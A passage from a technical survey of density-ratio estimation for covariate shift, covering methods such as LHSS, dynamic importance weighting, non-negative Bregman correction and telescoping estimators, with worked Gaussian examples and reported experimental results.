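2. Fit uLSIF to the projected samples, and use it to estimate the Pearson divergence, ½E_p[(w(z) − 1)²].
3. Rotate the projection in the direction that increases the estimate, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until it stops rising.
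4. Use the final uLSIF ratio as the weights.

Discarding information cannot raise the true divergence, so the projection with the highest divergence keeps the most shift. If only the first coordinate shifts by 1, projecting onto it gives a divergence of 0.86. Projecting onto a direction at 45 degrees gives 0.32, and a perpendicular direction gives zero. The search for the best projection can stop at a local optimum, so it needs several starting points.

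LHSS makes the ratio easier to estimate but doesn't reduce the noise that the true ratio adds. When all ten coordinates shift by 1, the ratio depends only on their sum, so projecting onto that single dimension keeps the whole shift, and the effective sample size of 10,000 examples is still 0.45.

Raising the effective sample size means discarding some of the shift, and the labels can be used to find which part is safe to discard. Stojanov and colleagues (2019) proposed a low-dimensional method that does this. Maia Polo and Vicente describe it as using sufficient dimension reduction, which seeks a projection that keeps all the information the inputs contain about the label. If only the first of the ten coordinates affects the output, keeping that coordinate alone raises the effective sample size from 0.45 to about 3,700. Principal component analysis keeps the directions of greatest variation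 without using the labels, so it may discard useful information.

The analysis by Stojanov and colleagues treats the projection as fixed in advance. Maia Polo and Vicente extend the result on effective sample size to projections learned from data, as long as those data are separate from the examples used afterwards. Because labels exist only for training inputs, there is also a risk that a feature that matters mainly in cell C, which has ten examples, will look useless in the training sample as a whole.

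Maia Polo and Vicente tested label-guided selection on ten regression datasets and on classification versions of the same data. They added noise features to bring most datasets up to 32 features, then split the data so that the effective sample size was below 1% of the training set. The method repeatedly adds the feature that most increases the estimated mutual information between the selected features and the label, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. It stops when the gain falls below 1% or after 15 features. They then estimated the weights using a logistic domain classifier with squares and products of the features. The table shows the average errors of decision trees, relative to an unweighted tree that uses all features.

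| Task | True weights, all features | Estimated weights, all features | Estimated weights, selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1.34 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| Classification | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.95 |

With all features, even the true weights made the predictions worse. Selecting features before weighting beat the unweighted tree in 15 of 20 comparisons, but the experiment did not include an unweighted tree trained on the selected features, so some of the gain may come from the selection. The experiment also used only the 75 splits per dataset in which training on deployment data helped most, which favors adaptation.

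### The four estimators on embeddings

Embedding coordinates can have very different scales. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 20 and the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1, the first supplies about a third of the average squared distance. Standardizing fixes this, but it must apply the same means and standard deviations to both samples. Standardizing each sample separately would erase the differences in mean and scale that we want to measure. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, it would make every true weight 1.

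A linear domain classifier is a natural first choice for an embedding because it doesn't depend on distances, but it still needs a penalty. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a flat boundary can usually separate two randomly assigned classes if there are fewer than about two points per dimension. With 768 coordinates and 1,000 pooled inputs, logistic regression can therefore separate the two samples perfectly even when there is no shift. Without a penalty, this drives the weights of the training inputs to zero. Log-linear KLIEP also needs a penalty.

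The original KLIEP and uLSIF use Gaussian kernels. In high dimensions, these kernels are nearly flat across the data when their width is the median distance between points, and nearly zero at almost every data point when the width is much smaller. Reducing the embedding to a few dozen dimensions first makes the width easier to choose. KMM can use a linear kernel instead, but if there are more examples than coordinates, many sets of weights fit equally well, so the weights need a penalty or a tight cap.

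*KMM-CP* also estimates densities on all 64 network features in its molecule experiments, which shows how much dimension affects the plug-in method. The table gives the coverage gaps averaged over the five datasets.

| Weights | Average coverage gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Density estimates, 64 dimensions | 0.242 |
| Density estimates, 8 dimensions | 0.140 |
| Logistic domain classifier, 64 dimensions | 0.178 |
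| KMM, 64 dimensions | 0.113 |

In 64 dimensions, density estimation was no better on average than no weighting, and a linear projection to eight dimensions removed over 40% of its gap. The logistic classifier did worse than no weighting on the HIV data, which its average doesn't show. For KMM, the researchers chose the kernel width at which a statistical test would most reliably detect a difference between the two samples (maximum test power). Unlike the median rule, this criterion takes the shift itself into account.

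### Style and length

Embeddings encode many features unrelated to the label, such as a document's length and formatting or a photograph's brightness. Suppose that deployment documents differ from training documents by one standard deviation in topic and three in length, the two are independent, and only topic affects the loss. The mean squared weight is e for topic and e⁹ for length. With 10,000 examples, the effective sample size is about 3,700 if we weight by topic alone and 0.45 if we weight by both.

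The domain classifier's AUC does little to show that length is responsible. It is 0.98 with length alone and 0.99 with length and topic. Training a second classifier on length alone and comparing it with the first reveals the problem.

One remedy is to predict each embedding coordinate from length and keep only the residuals. The regression should be fitted on the training sample alone, because topic and length change together in the pooled data, and a regression fitted there would also remove part of the topic shift. The model's loss should first be plotted against length, because removing length recreates the sarcasm problem if long documents are harder for the model.

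### Shifts that text representations miss

A high effective sample size can mean that the shift is mild or that the representation does not capture it. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) found the latter on mathematics problems. The training distribution was MATH, a set of competition problems, and the deployment distributions were two altered versions of it, one changing surface details such as the numbers and the other changing the reasoning required. They estimated how well the language model GPT-4.1 would do on the altered problems by combining density ratios with a model of the outcome. They computed both from text representations ranging from word-category counts to older language models and GPT-4.1 itself.

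The standard adjusted estimates were too optimistic for both versions, and more so for the version with changed reasoning. For most of the representations, the mean squared weight on that version was about 1.2, or an effective sample size of 83 per 100 examples. Problems that require different reasoning looked almost the same in these representations. The estimated shift was much larger with GPT-4.1's own representation. One of the word-based representations gave a negative mean squared weight, which is impossible, so the estimate had failed. Memorization may also explain part of the drop in performance, because the researchers expected GPT-4.1 to have seen MATH in training.

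They bound the error caused by the missing information by

ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

Here σ measures how badly the representation predicts the loss, and ν² is the mean squared weight computed from the representation. C_Y measures how much the missing information would add to the prediction of the loss, C_D measures how much it would add to the ratio, and ρ measures how closely the two additions are related. In the sarcasm example, C_Yσ is 0.15, C_D is 1.33, and ρ and ν are both 1, so the bound is 0.20, which equals the error.

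The data determine only σ and ν. Lin and colleagues suggest gauging the other three by hiding known features and measuring the effect. They also trained models to minimize the worst case under the bound. On two text datasets, assuming some missing information improved deployment performance, but assuming too much made it worse.

### Dynamic importance weighting

Fang and colleagues point out that estimating weights from a predictor's own features is circular. Good weights require good features, but training the network that produces those features requires good weights. A network trained without weights has features biased toward the training distribution.

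Their answer, dynamic importance weighting, alternates between the two tasks in every mini-batch, the small group of examples used for one training step:

1. Pass a batch of training examples and a batch of deployment examples through the current network.
2. Run KMM on the network's features, separately for each class, or on its loss values.
3. Multiply the training losses by the resulting weights and update the network.

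Matching loss values reduces each example to a single number, which avoids the problem of high dimension. The weights need to be right only for the current network's loss, and they are recomputed for the next batch. But computing losses on deployment data requires labels for that data. The experiments used 1,000 correctly labeled images for the tests with mislabeled training data and ten images per class for the tests with changed class proportions. Neither setting is covariate shift. If the deployment inputs are unlabeled, only the version that matches features can be used, and it must omit the separate step for each class. The paper doesn't test that version.

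The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, when 40% of the training labels were wrong. In the static rows, the weights come from a network trained beforehand and stay fixed.

| What KMM matches | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 44.3% | 10.6% |
| Static features | 65.6% | 11.7% |
| Dynamic features | 78.8% | not applicable |
| Static losses | 76.4% | 47.4% |
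| Dynamic losses | 80.4% | 53.7% |

Features helped greatly on CIFAR-10, but static features hardly helped on CIFAR-100. The dynamic feature version can't run on CIFAR-100 because a mini-batch contains too few images of each of the 100 classes. Loss values have an unusual advantage in these tests, since a mislabeled image tends to have a high loss. Correctly labeled images from an underrepresented part of the input space need not have a high loss.

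The gains were much smaller when the class proportions changed. On pictures of clothing, with some classes 200 times as common as others in training, accuracy was 79.1% without weights, 80.3% with KMM on raw inputs, 81.4% with dynamic weighting and 80.2% with the true weights. The spread between runs was one to two percentage points, so these differences are weak evidence. Dynamic weighting did estimate the weights more accurately, with an average absolute error of 0.46, compared with 1.03 for KMM on raw inputs.

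The original method solves a full KMM problem for every batch. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a few gradient steps that start from the previous weights. This cut training time by more than 95% on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It also lets KLIEP and LSIF run in the same system as KMM. The table compares their accuracy, again with 40% of training labels wrong.

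| Estimator | CIFAR-10, features | CIFAR-10, losses | CIFAR-10, losses, 10 clean images | ImageNet-1K, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMM | 81.3% | 86.7% | 82.1% | 64.7% |
| KLIEP | 85.5% | 87.1% | 86.1% | 65.9% |
| LSIF | 81.3% | 84.4% | 65.0% | 64.2% |

Unweighted training reached 57.7% on ImageNet-1K. KLIEP was the most accurate of the three in every column, and its lead was largest on features and with very few clean images. But when 30% of labels were moved to a neighboring class, KMM was slightly ahead of KLIEP on both features and losses.

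*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* addresses covariate shift directly and estimates the ratio twice, first on the original inputs and then in a learned latent space. Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, apply importance weighting to training language models on human preferences. One of their three tests is fairly close to covariate shift, with training prompts that mixed science and science fiction and deployment prompts about science only. According to the paper's poster, win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer) improved more in this test and in one about harmlessness than in the third, about cultural preferences.

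## Neural-network ratio estimators and widely separated distributions

The estimators applied to embeddings so far fit a simple function, such as a sum of kernels or a linear classifier, to features from a network. A neural network can also be the ratio estimator itself, taking an input x and returning ŵ(x). This removes the need to choose kernels, but a flexible network can lower its training loss by memorizing the two samples, even if the true ratio is small everywhere. Also, if the two distributions are very far apart, a badly wrong ratio can have almost the same loss as the right one, even if the model has exactly the right form.

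### A loss with no lower limit

The least-squares objective is J(ŵ) = ½E_p[ŵ²] − E_q[ŵ]. Suppose a network returns 0 at every training input and some number M at every deployment input. The objective is then −M, which falls without limit as M grows. Every training example also gets a weight of zero, as with a domain classifier that has memorized its samples.

This can't happen in the three-cell example, because the training and deployment inputs in a cell share one weight. Raising C's weight lowers the second term but raises the first, and the two effects balance at a weight of 5. Continuous inputs almost never coincide. Wide kernels still give neighboring inputs similar weights, but a large network can weight each input separately.

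Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call this train-loss hacking. Capping the network's output doesn't prevent it, because the network then returns the cap at every deployment input. The logistic loss can't fall below zero, but a network can still bring it close to zero by memorizing the samples. In their tests, the logistic loss was not immune to train-loss hacking but was more robust than the other uncorrected losses.

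### The non-negative correction

Their remedy needs an upper bound R on the true ratio. Choose a constant C below 1/R and split the objective in two:

J(ŵ) = ½(E_p[ŵ²] − C E_q[ŵ²]) − E_q[ŵ − (C/2)ŵ²].

The first part equals half the integral of ŵ²(p − Cq). Since q never exceeds R times p, p − Cq is never negative, and neither is this part when we average over the whole distributions. On finite samples a memorizing network can make it hugely negative. Kato and Teshima therefore replace it with zero whenever it is negative:

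(½Ê_p[ŵ²] − (C/2)Ê_q[ŵ²])₊ − Ê_q[ŵ − (C/2)ŵ²],

where the hats denote sample averages and (·)₊ means the larger of the quantity and zero. The same construction works for other members of the Bregman family. For KLIEP's loss, the corrected part is Ê_p[ŵ] − CÊ_q[ŵ].

In practice they add a heuristic. If the first part of the objective is negative in a mini-batch, the algorithm takes a step to raise that part instead of lowering the whole objective. Results were similar without the heuristic, and their error bounds apply to that version.

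For the three cells, the largest ratio is 5, so C must be below 0.2. With C = 0.15, the first part is 0.47 at the true weights, so the correction has no effect there. If we instead guess a bound of 2, then C = 0.5 and the correction takes effect too early. Even with unlimited data, the weights become 0.92, 1.62 and 2.33 instead of 1/3, 1 and 5, and the rescaled loss estimate is 0.23 instead of 0.38.

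The correction gives the objective a lower bound of −1/(2C), but a network can still minimize the objective by memorizing the data. If it can take any value at any point, it reaches the bound by returning 1/C at every deployment input, as long as its mean square over the training inputs is at most 1/C. Pushing the training estimates all the way to zero no longer lowers the objective further. The rest of the protection against memorizing has to come from the network's limited complexity, which the error bounds assume. Kato and Teshima prove the same convergence rate as for kernel uLSIF if the network class also contains the true ratio.

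### Tests of the correction

Their first tests were on outlier detection, where the ratio compares known normal images with a mixed set and a low ratio marks an outlier. On CIFAR-10, the correction raised the average AUC of a least-squares network by 0.157, but performance depended on the guessed bound. With each class in turn as the normal class, a guess of 3 gave AUCs from 0.82 to 0.96, a guess of 10 gave 0.77 to 0.93, and a guess of 1 gave about 0.5, which is chance level. The normal class made up a tenth of the mixed set, so the true ratio could reach 10, but a guess of 3 worked better than 10 for all ten classes. However, AUC measures only the ranking, so a bound that flattens the weights can still score well.

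A second test evaluated the ratio estimates directly, using the Gaussian example in which the only change is a shift of 1 in the first coordinate's mean. Each sample had 1,000 inputs. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Dimensions | uLSIF with kernels | Network, uncorrected | Corrected, guessed bound 2 | Corrected, guessed bound 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 1.68 | 2.69 | 1.31 | 3.10 |
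| 30 | 1.79 | 3.72 | 1.49 | 5.43 |
| 50 | 1.79 | 8.72 | 1.61 | 8.80 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 4.85 | 1.63 | 11.56 |

(The paper labels these settings C, but values above 1 make sense only as guesses of the bound.)

With a guess of 2, the correction lowered the network's error in every row, but with a guess of 20 it raised the error in 20 dimensions or more. Giving every input a weight of 1 produces a mean squared error of e − 1 ≈ 1.72 in any number of dimensions. uLSIF did no better than this in 20 dimensions or more, and in 100 dimensions the corrected network improved on it by only 5%. The true ratio has no upper bound, so a guess of 2 is incorrect and lowers the error by flattening the estimate.

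Kato and Teshima tested covariate shift correction in an appendix. They trained a regression on 2,000 Amazon reviews of one kind of product and predicted the ratings of 2,000 reviews of another. The networks received 10,000 word features, while the kernel methods and the regression used 100 principal components. The errors below are one minus the AUC, and this report averages them over the pairs of products.

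| Weights | Different products (12 pairs) | Same product (4 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.084 |
| Network, uncorrected least squares | 0.153 | 0.084 |
| KLIEP with kernels | 0.148 | 0.079 |
| uLSIF with kernels | 0.145 | 0.079 |
| Network, corrected least squares | 0.142 | 0.077 |

The uncorrected network matched the unweighted model to three decimals on all 16 pairs, as it would if it gave every training example the same weight. The corrected network lowered the error by 7% when the products differed and by 8% when they were the same. When the products are the same, there is no shift to correct and the right weights are all 1, so most of the gain probably comes from something other than correcting shift. For example, weights whose average isn't 1 may have changed the effective strength of the regression's penalty.

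### Constraints on the weights

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* takes a different approach to the same loss. Its network minimizes the least-squares objective subject to two kinds of constraint:

E_p[ŵ(x)] = 1, and E_p[ŵ(x)g(x)] = E_q[g(x)] for a few chosen functions g.

The training procedure uses an augmented Lagrangian to enforce these identities, which an analyst would otherwise use to check a finished estimate. For a constraint with violation v, such as the average weight minus one, the objective gains the terms λv + (η/2)v², and after each step λ grows by a multiple of v. If the average weight stays above one, λ keeps rising until it pushes the average back down. The factor multiplying v in this update has to be small, since values of 1 or more made the ratio collapse or explode in one sweep.

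Normalization rules out the solution in which every training weight is zero, but it does not bound the objective from below, because the constraints apply only to the weights at the training inputs. For example, when there is no shift, a network could return 1 at every training input and any number at the deployment inputs.

The paper's controlled test shows some overfitting of this kind. The inputs shift from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1), with 10,000 in each sample. After 2,000 steps, the error in the estimated ratio was 0.127 without constraints, 0.094 with normalization, and 0.080 when the averages of x and x² also had to match. But the unconstrained network's error had fallen to about 0.065 near step 200 before rising again. Stopping early would have reduced the error more than the constraints did, and the held-out value of J could have shown when to stop. The unconstrained network passed every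 moment check at the end, despite its error.

With larger shifts, the network underestimated the largest weights. For a shift of 2, the true effective sample size is 1.8% of the sample. The network's weights gave 4.3%, and capping them raised this to 6.0%. The paper counts this increase as a recovery, although it moves the estimate further from the true value.

### What the guarantee covers

The network comes with a PAC-Bayes guarantee, which bounds the loss of a predictor drawn at random from a distribution ρ that the learner may choose after seeing the data. Let π be a distribution fixed in advance, and scale the weighted loss to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weighted loss exceeds the weighted training loss by at most

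√[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1)]

for every ρ at once, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With n = 10,000, a divergence of 5 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.031. If weights can reach 5, scaling back multiplies it by 5, to 0.16. An "anytime" version holds at all sample sizes together, so that one can watch the bound and stop when it is low enough. With the paper's settings, it adds about 0.05 in this example.

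The bound covers only sampling noise in the loss under the estimated weights ŵ. The deployment loss differs from this loss by the effect of errors in ŵ, which the bound leaves as a separate, unknown term. These errors are the hardest part of the problem to check.

The real-data tests do concern covariate shift correction. In one, a model is trained on early records of a bank's marketing calls and deployed on later ones. In the other five, an income classifier is trained on one US state and deployed in another. Compared with unweighted training, training with the network's weights lowered the median deployment loss by up to 5.9% for the classifier trained on California and deployed in South Dakota, and by 1.4 to 2.8% for three other pairs of states. For the one trained on Florida and deployed in Alaska, it raised the loss by 1.9 to 5.9%, depending on the constraints.

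The paper also reports success against KLIEP and uLSIF on five of the six splits. It counted a split as a success if the network's loss was no more than 2% above theirs, and it used the best of three versions of the network on each split. KLIEP and uLSIF both used the median kernel width without tuning. Their effective sample sizes were about 97% of the sample, so they were practically equivalent to the unweighted model. The result therefore shows little about how KLIEP and uLSIF perform when properly tuned. A logistic domain classifier, with effective sample sizes of 9 to 28%, was a more meaningful comparison, and the network beat it on five splits.

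A bound meant to hold 95% of the time covered the measured deployment loss in every run on three splits, but in only 40%, 30% and none of the runs on the other three. The paper attributes these failures to changes in the label proportions, which were largest on the bank data, where the share of positive cases rose from 8.7% to 50.6%. The pattern fits that explanation, but label proportions also change under pure covariate shift whenever the inputs move toward regions with more positive cases. Errors in the ratio or the cap of 5 on the weights could also have contributed to the failures.

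### When the samples separate almost perfectly

The second weakness does not depend on the classifier's flexibility. If the training inputs follow N(0,1) and the deployment inputs follow N(10,1), the true log ratio is 10x − 50. The best classifier has its boundary at x = 5 and misclassifies about one in 3.5 million inputs.

The wrong log ratio 5x − 25 has the same boundary, and its average log loss is higher by only about one part in a million, so the two are very hard to distinguish with samples of 10,000. Yet at x = 0 the two ratios differ by a factor of e²⁵, or 72 billion. If the samples separate completely, as they almost surely will at this size, steeper slopes always fit better, and the estimate depends on the penalty or on when training stops.

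Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They found that it appears when the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the numerator density to the denominator density exceeds about 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). In the example above, the divergence is 50 nats. In their one-dimensional test, which compared a very narrow normal distribution with a broad one, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

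### Ten small steps instead of one

Telescoping estimation builds a chain of distributions p₀, p₁, …, p_m that starts at the training distribution and ends at the deployment distribution. The ratio is then a product in which all the intermediate densities cancel:

q(x)/p(x) = [p₁(x)/p₀(x)] × [p₂(x)/p₁(x)] × … × [p_m(x)/p_{m−1}(x)].

Each factor compares neighbors that overlap heavily, so an ordinary classifier can estimate it.

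In the example, let p_k = N(k,1) for k = 0 to 10. The log ratio of each neighboring pair is x − k − ½. Adding these for k = 0 to 9 gives 10x − 45 − 5 = 10x − 50, which is the true log ratio of p_10 to p_0. The best classifier for a neighboring pair errs on 31% of inputs, so the two distributions overlap enough for samples to be informative about the slope.

We have no samples from the intermediate distributions, so Rhodes and colleagues make them. They pair a random input x₀ from one end with a random input x_m from the other and compute

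x_k = √(1 − α_k²) x₀ + α_k x_m,

with α_k rising from 0 to 1. With α_k = k/10, this produces exactly the distributions N(k,1) in the example. For discrete data, they replace one block of coordinates after another. The classifiers share most of a network, with a small separate output stage for each step, and training minimizes the average of their logistic losses.

In the one-dimensional test, telescoping was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. The larger experiments covered two other uses of density ratios:

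- Mutual information measures how far the joint distribution of two variables departs from independence, and is the average of a log density ratio. For grids of handwritten characters, telescoping estimated values of about 35 nats accurately. As the grids grew from four to nine characters, features learned this way lost about 3% in accuracy on a classification task, while those from single-ratio methods lost 20 to 60%.
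- A model of handwritten digits can multiply a known density by an estimated ratio. The table gives its quality in estimated bits per pixel, where lower is better.

| Known density | By itself | With a single ratio | With telescoping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.35 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| Neural density model | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

The gain is largest where the known density is furthest from the digits, as the theory suggests. None of these main experiments used the ratios to correct covariate shift.

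That use is harder, because it needs accurate weights at the training inputs. Only the first of the ten classifiers in the example has much training data near x = 0. The last one was trained on inputs near 9 and 10, so it has to extrapolate. With 1,000 inputs per step, each slope has a standard error of about 0.055. If the ten errors are independent, the estimated log ratio at x = 0 has a standard error of about 1, so the weight is typically wrong by a factor of nearly three, even though every classifier has the right form. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, identifies this as the method's drawback, since every intermediate ratio adds its own estimation error.

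Rhodes and colleagues noticed the mismatch between training and evaluation inputs but saw no harm from it in their experiments, and suspected that sharing the network helped. But *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, 2023) found that the leading estimators performed poorly on well-separated distributions, and attributed this to the same mismatch.

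### One classifier for the whole chain

Srivastava's alternative is a single classifier with K + 2 classes, one for each end distribution and one for each of K auxiliary distributions that overlap with both. Its score for a class estimates the log density of that class, up to a term that all classes share. The difference between the two end scores therefore estimates the log ratio. With the eleven distributions of the example, the score for class k is kx − k²/2, and the scores for classes 10 and 0 differ by 10x − 50. All the samples train the same classifier, so no part of it is applied to inputs from a region missing from its training data.

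Srivastava reports better results than earlier methods in estimating ratios and mutual information and in learning representations, but these tasks again do not include covariate shift correction. With a very flexible classifier, the estimate at x = 0 still depends on the form of the model, because the true probability of class 10 there is about 10⁻²² and the loss barely changes if the classifier outputs 10⁻¹¹ instead.

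### Infinitely many steps

*Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification* (2021) lets the number of steps grow without limit. Let p_t move continuously from the training distribution at t = 0 to the deployment distribution at t = 1. Then

log w(x) = ∫₀¹ s(x,t) dt, where s(x,t) = ∂ log p_t(x)/∂t.

The function s is called the time score. If p_t is N(10t,1), the time score is 10(x − 10t), and its integral from 0 to 1 is again 10x − 50.

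The paper writes the output of a classifier for two neighboring distributions, separated by a short time Δt, as ½ + ¼s(x,t)Δt. A probability this close to one half has log odds of about s(x,t)Δt, which is the log ratio for that step. As Δt shrinks, minimizing the usual classification loss becomes the same as minimizing the squared error in the time score s(x,t). One network can then take both x and t as inputs, and the user doesn't have to choose the number of steps, although the path still matters.

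The true time score is unknown, so fitting it takes extra work. In *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025) describe existing methods as computationally demanding and sometimes inaccurate. They introduce a conditioning variable that gives the objective a closed form. The time score at x equals the average of the conditional time scores over the values of the variable that could have led to x. If the conditional distributions are simple, such as normal distributions around a point on a known path, their time scores have known formulas, and the network can learn the average by ordinary regression. Yu and colleagues report faster learning and ratios at least as accurate as those of earlier methods, and they prove a bound on the error of the estimated ratio.

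### Moving both samples into a feature space

*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) changes the inputs instead of the path. It trains a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps data to a simple distribution, on a mixture of both samples. Any standard method can then estimate the ratio from the transformed inputs, because an invertible transformation leaves the ratio unchanged. The paper finds that the ratio is easier to learn in the new space. Its tests include mutual information estimation, targeted image generation and domain adaptation, which is the task closest to covariate shift correction. The drawback is having to train the flow, which may need to be very large for complex data.

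For the same reason, a flow can't make two separated distributions harder for the best classifier to tell apart. In the N(0,1) to N(10,1) example, a flow that turns the pooled inputs into a standard normal distribution sends nearly all training inputs to the negative half and nearly all deployment inputs to the positive half. The two groups now touch at zero, but the best classifier's error rate, the divergence of 50 nats and the effective sample size are all unchanged. The benefit of the flow is a ratio that suits the estimator's kernels or network better.

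### An accurate ratio can still be useless as a weight

For covariate shift, that last limit is the decisive one. The mean squared weight over the training distribution equals the mean weight over the deployment distribution. By Jensen's inequality, an average is at least as large as the exponential of the average logarithm, so

E_p[w(x)²] = E_q[w(x)] ≥ exp(E_q[log w(x)]) = e^KL,

where KL is the divergence from the deployment to the training distribution. The effective sample size is therefore at most about n/e^KL. At 20 nats, where single classifiers begin to fail, an effective sample size of one takes at least 485 million training examples. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the mean squared weight is e^(2KL), so the example with 50 nats would need about e¹⁰⁰. At 3 nats, the effective sample size is already below 5% of the sample.

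No estimator can change this, because it holds for the true ratio. In the example, the deployment inputs lie mostly between 7 and 13, while only about one training input in a billion exceeds 6.

Mutual information and divergence estimates are much less sensitive to errors in the ratio, because they average its logarithm. An error of 1 in the log ratio is 2% of a 50-nat divergence, but it changes a training weight by a factor of 2.7. A neural estimator's success on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that it will work for importance weighting. Neural estimators are more useful when the shift is only a nat or two and the ratio has a complicated shape. In that setting, the main danger is memorization rather than the density chasm.
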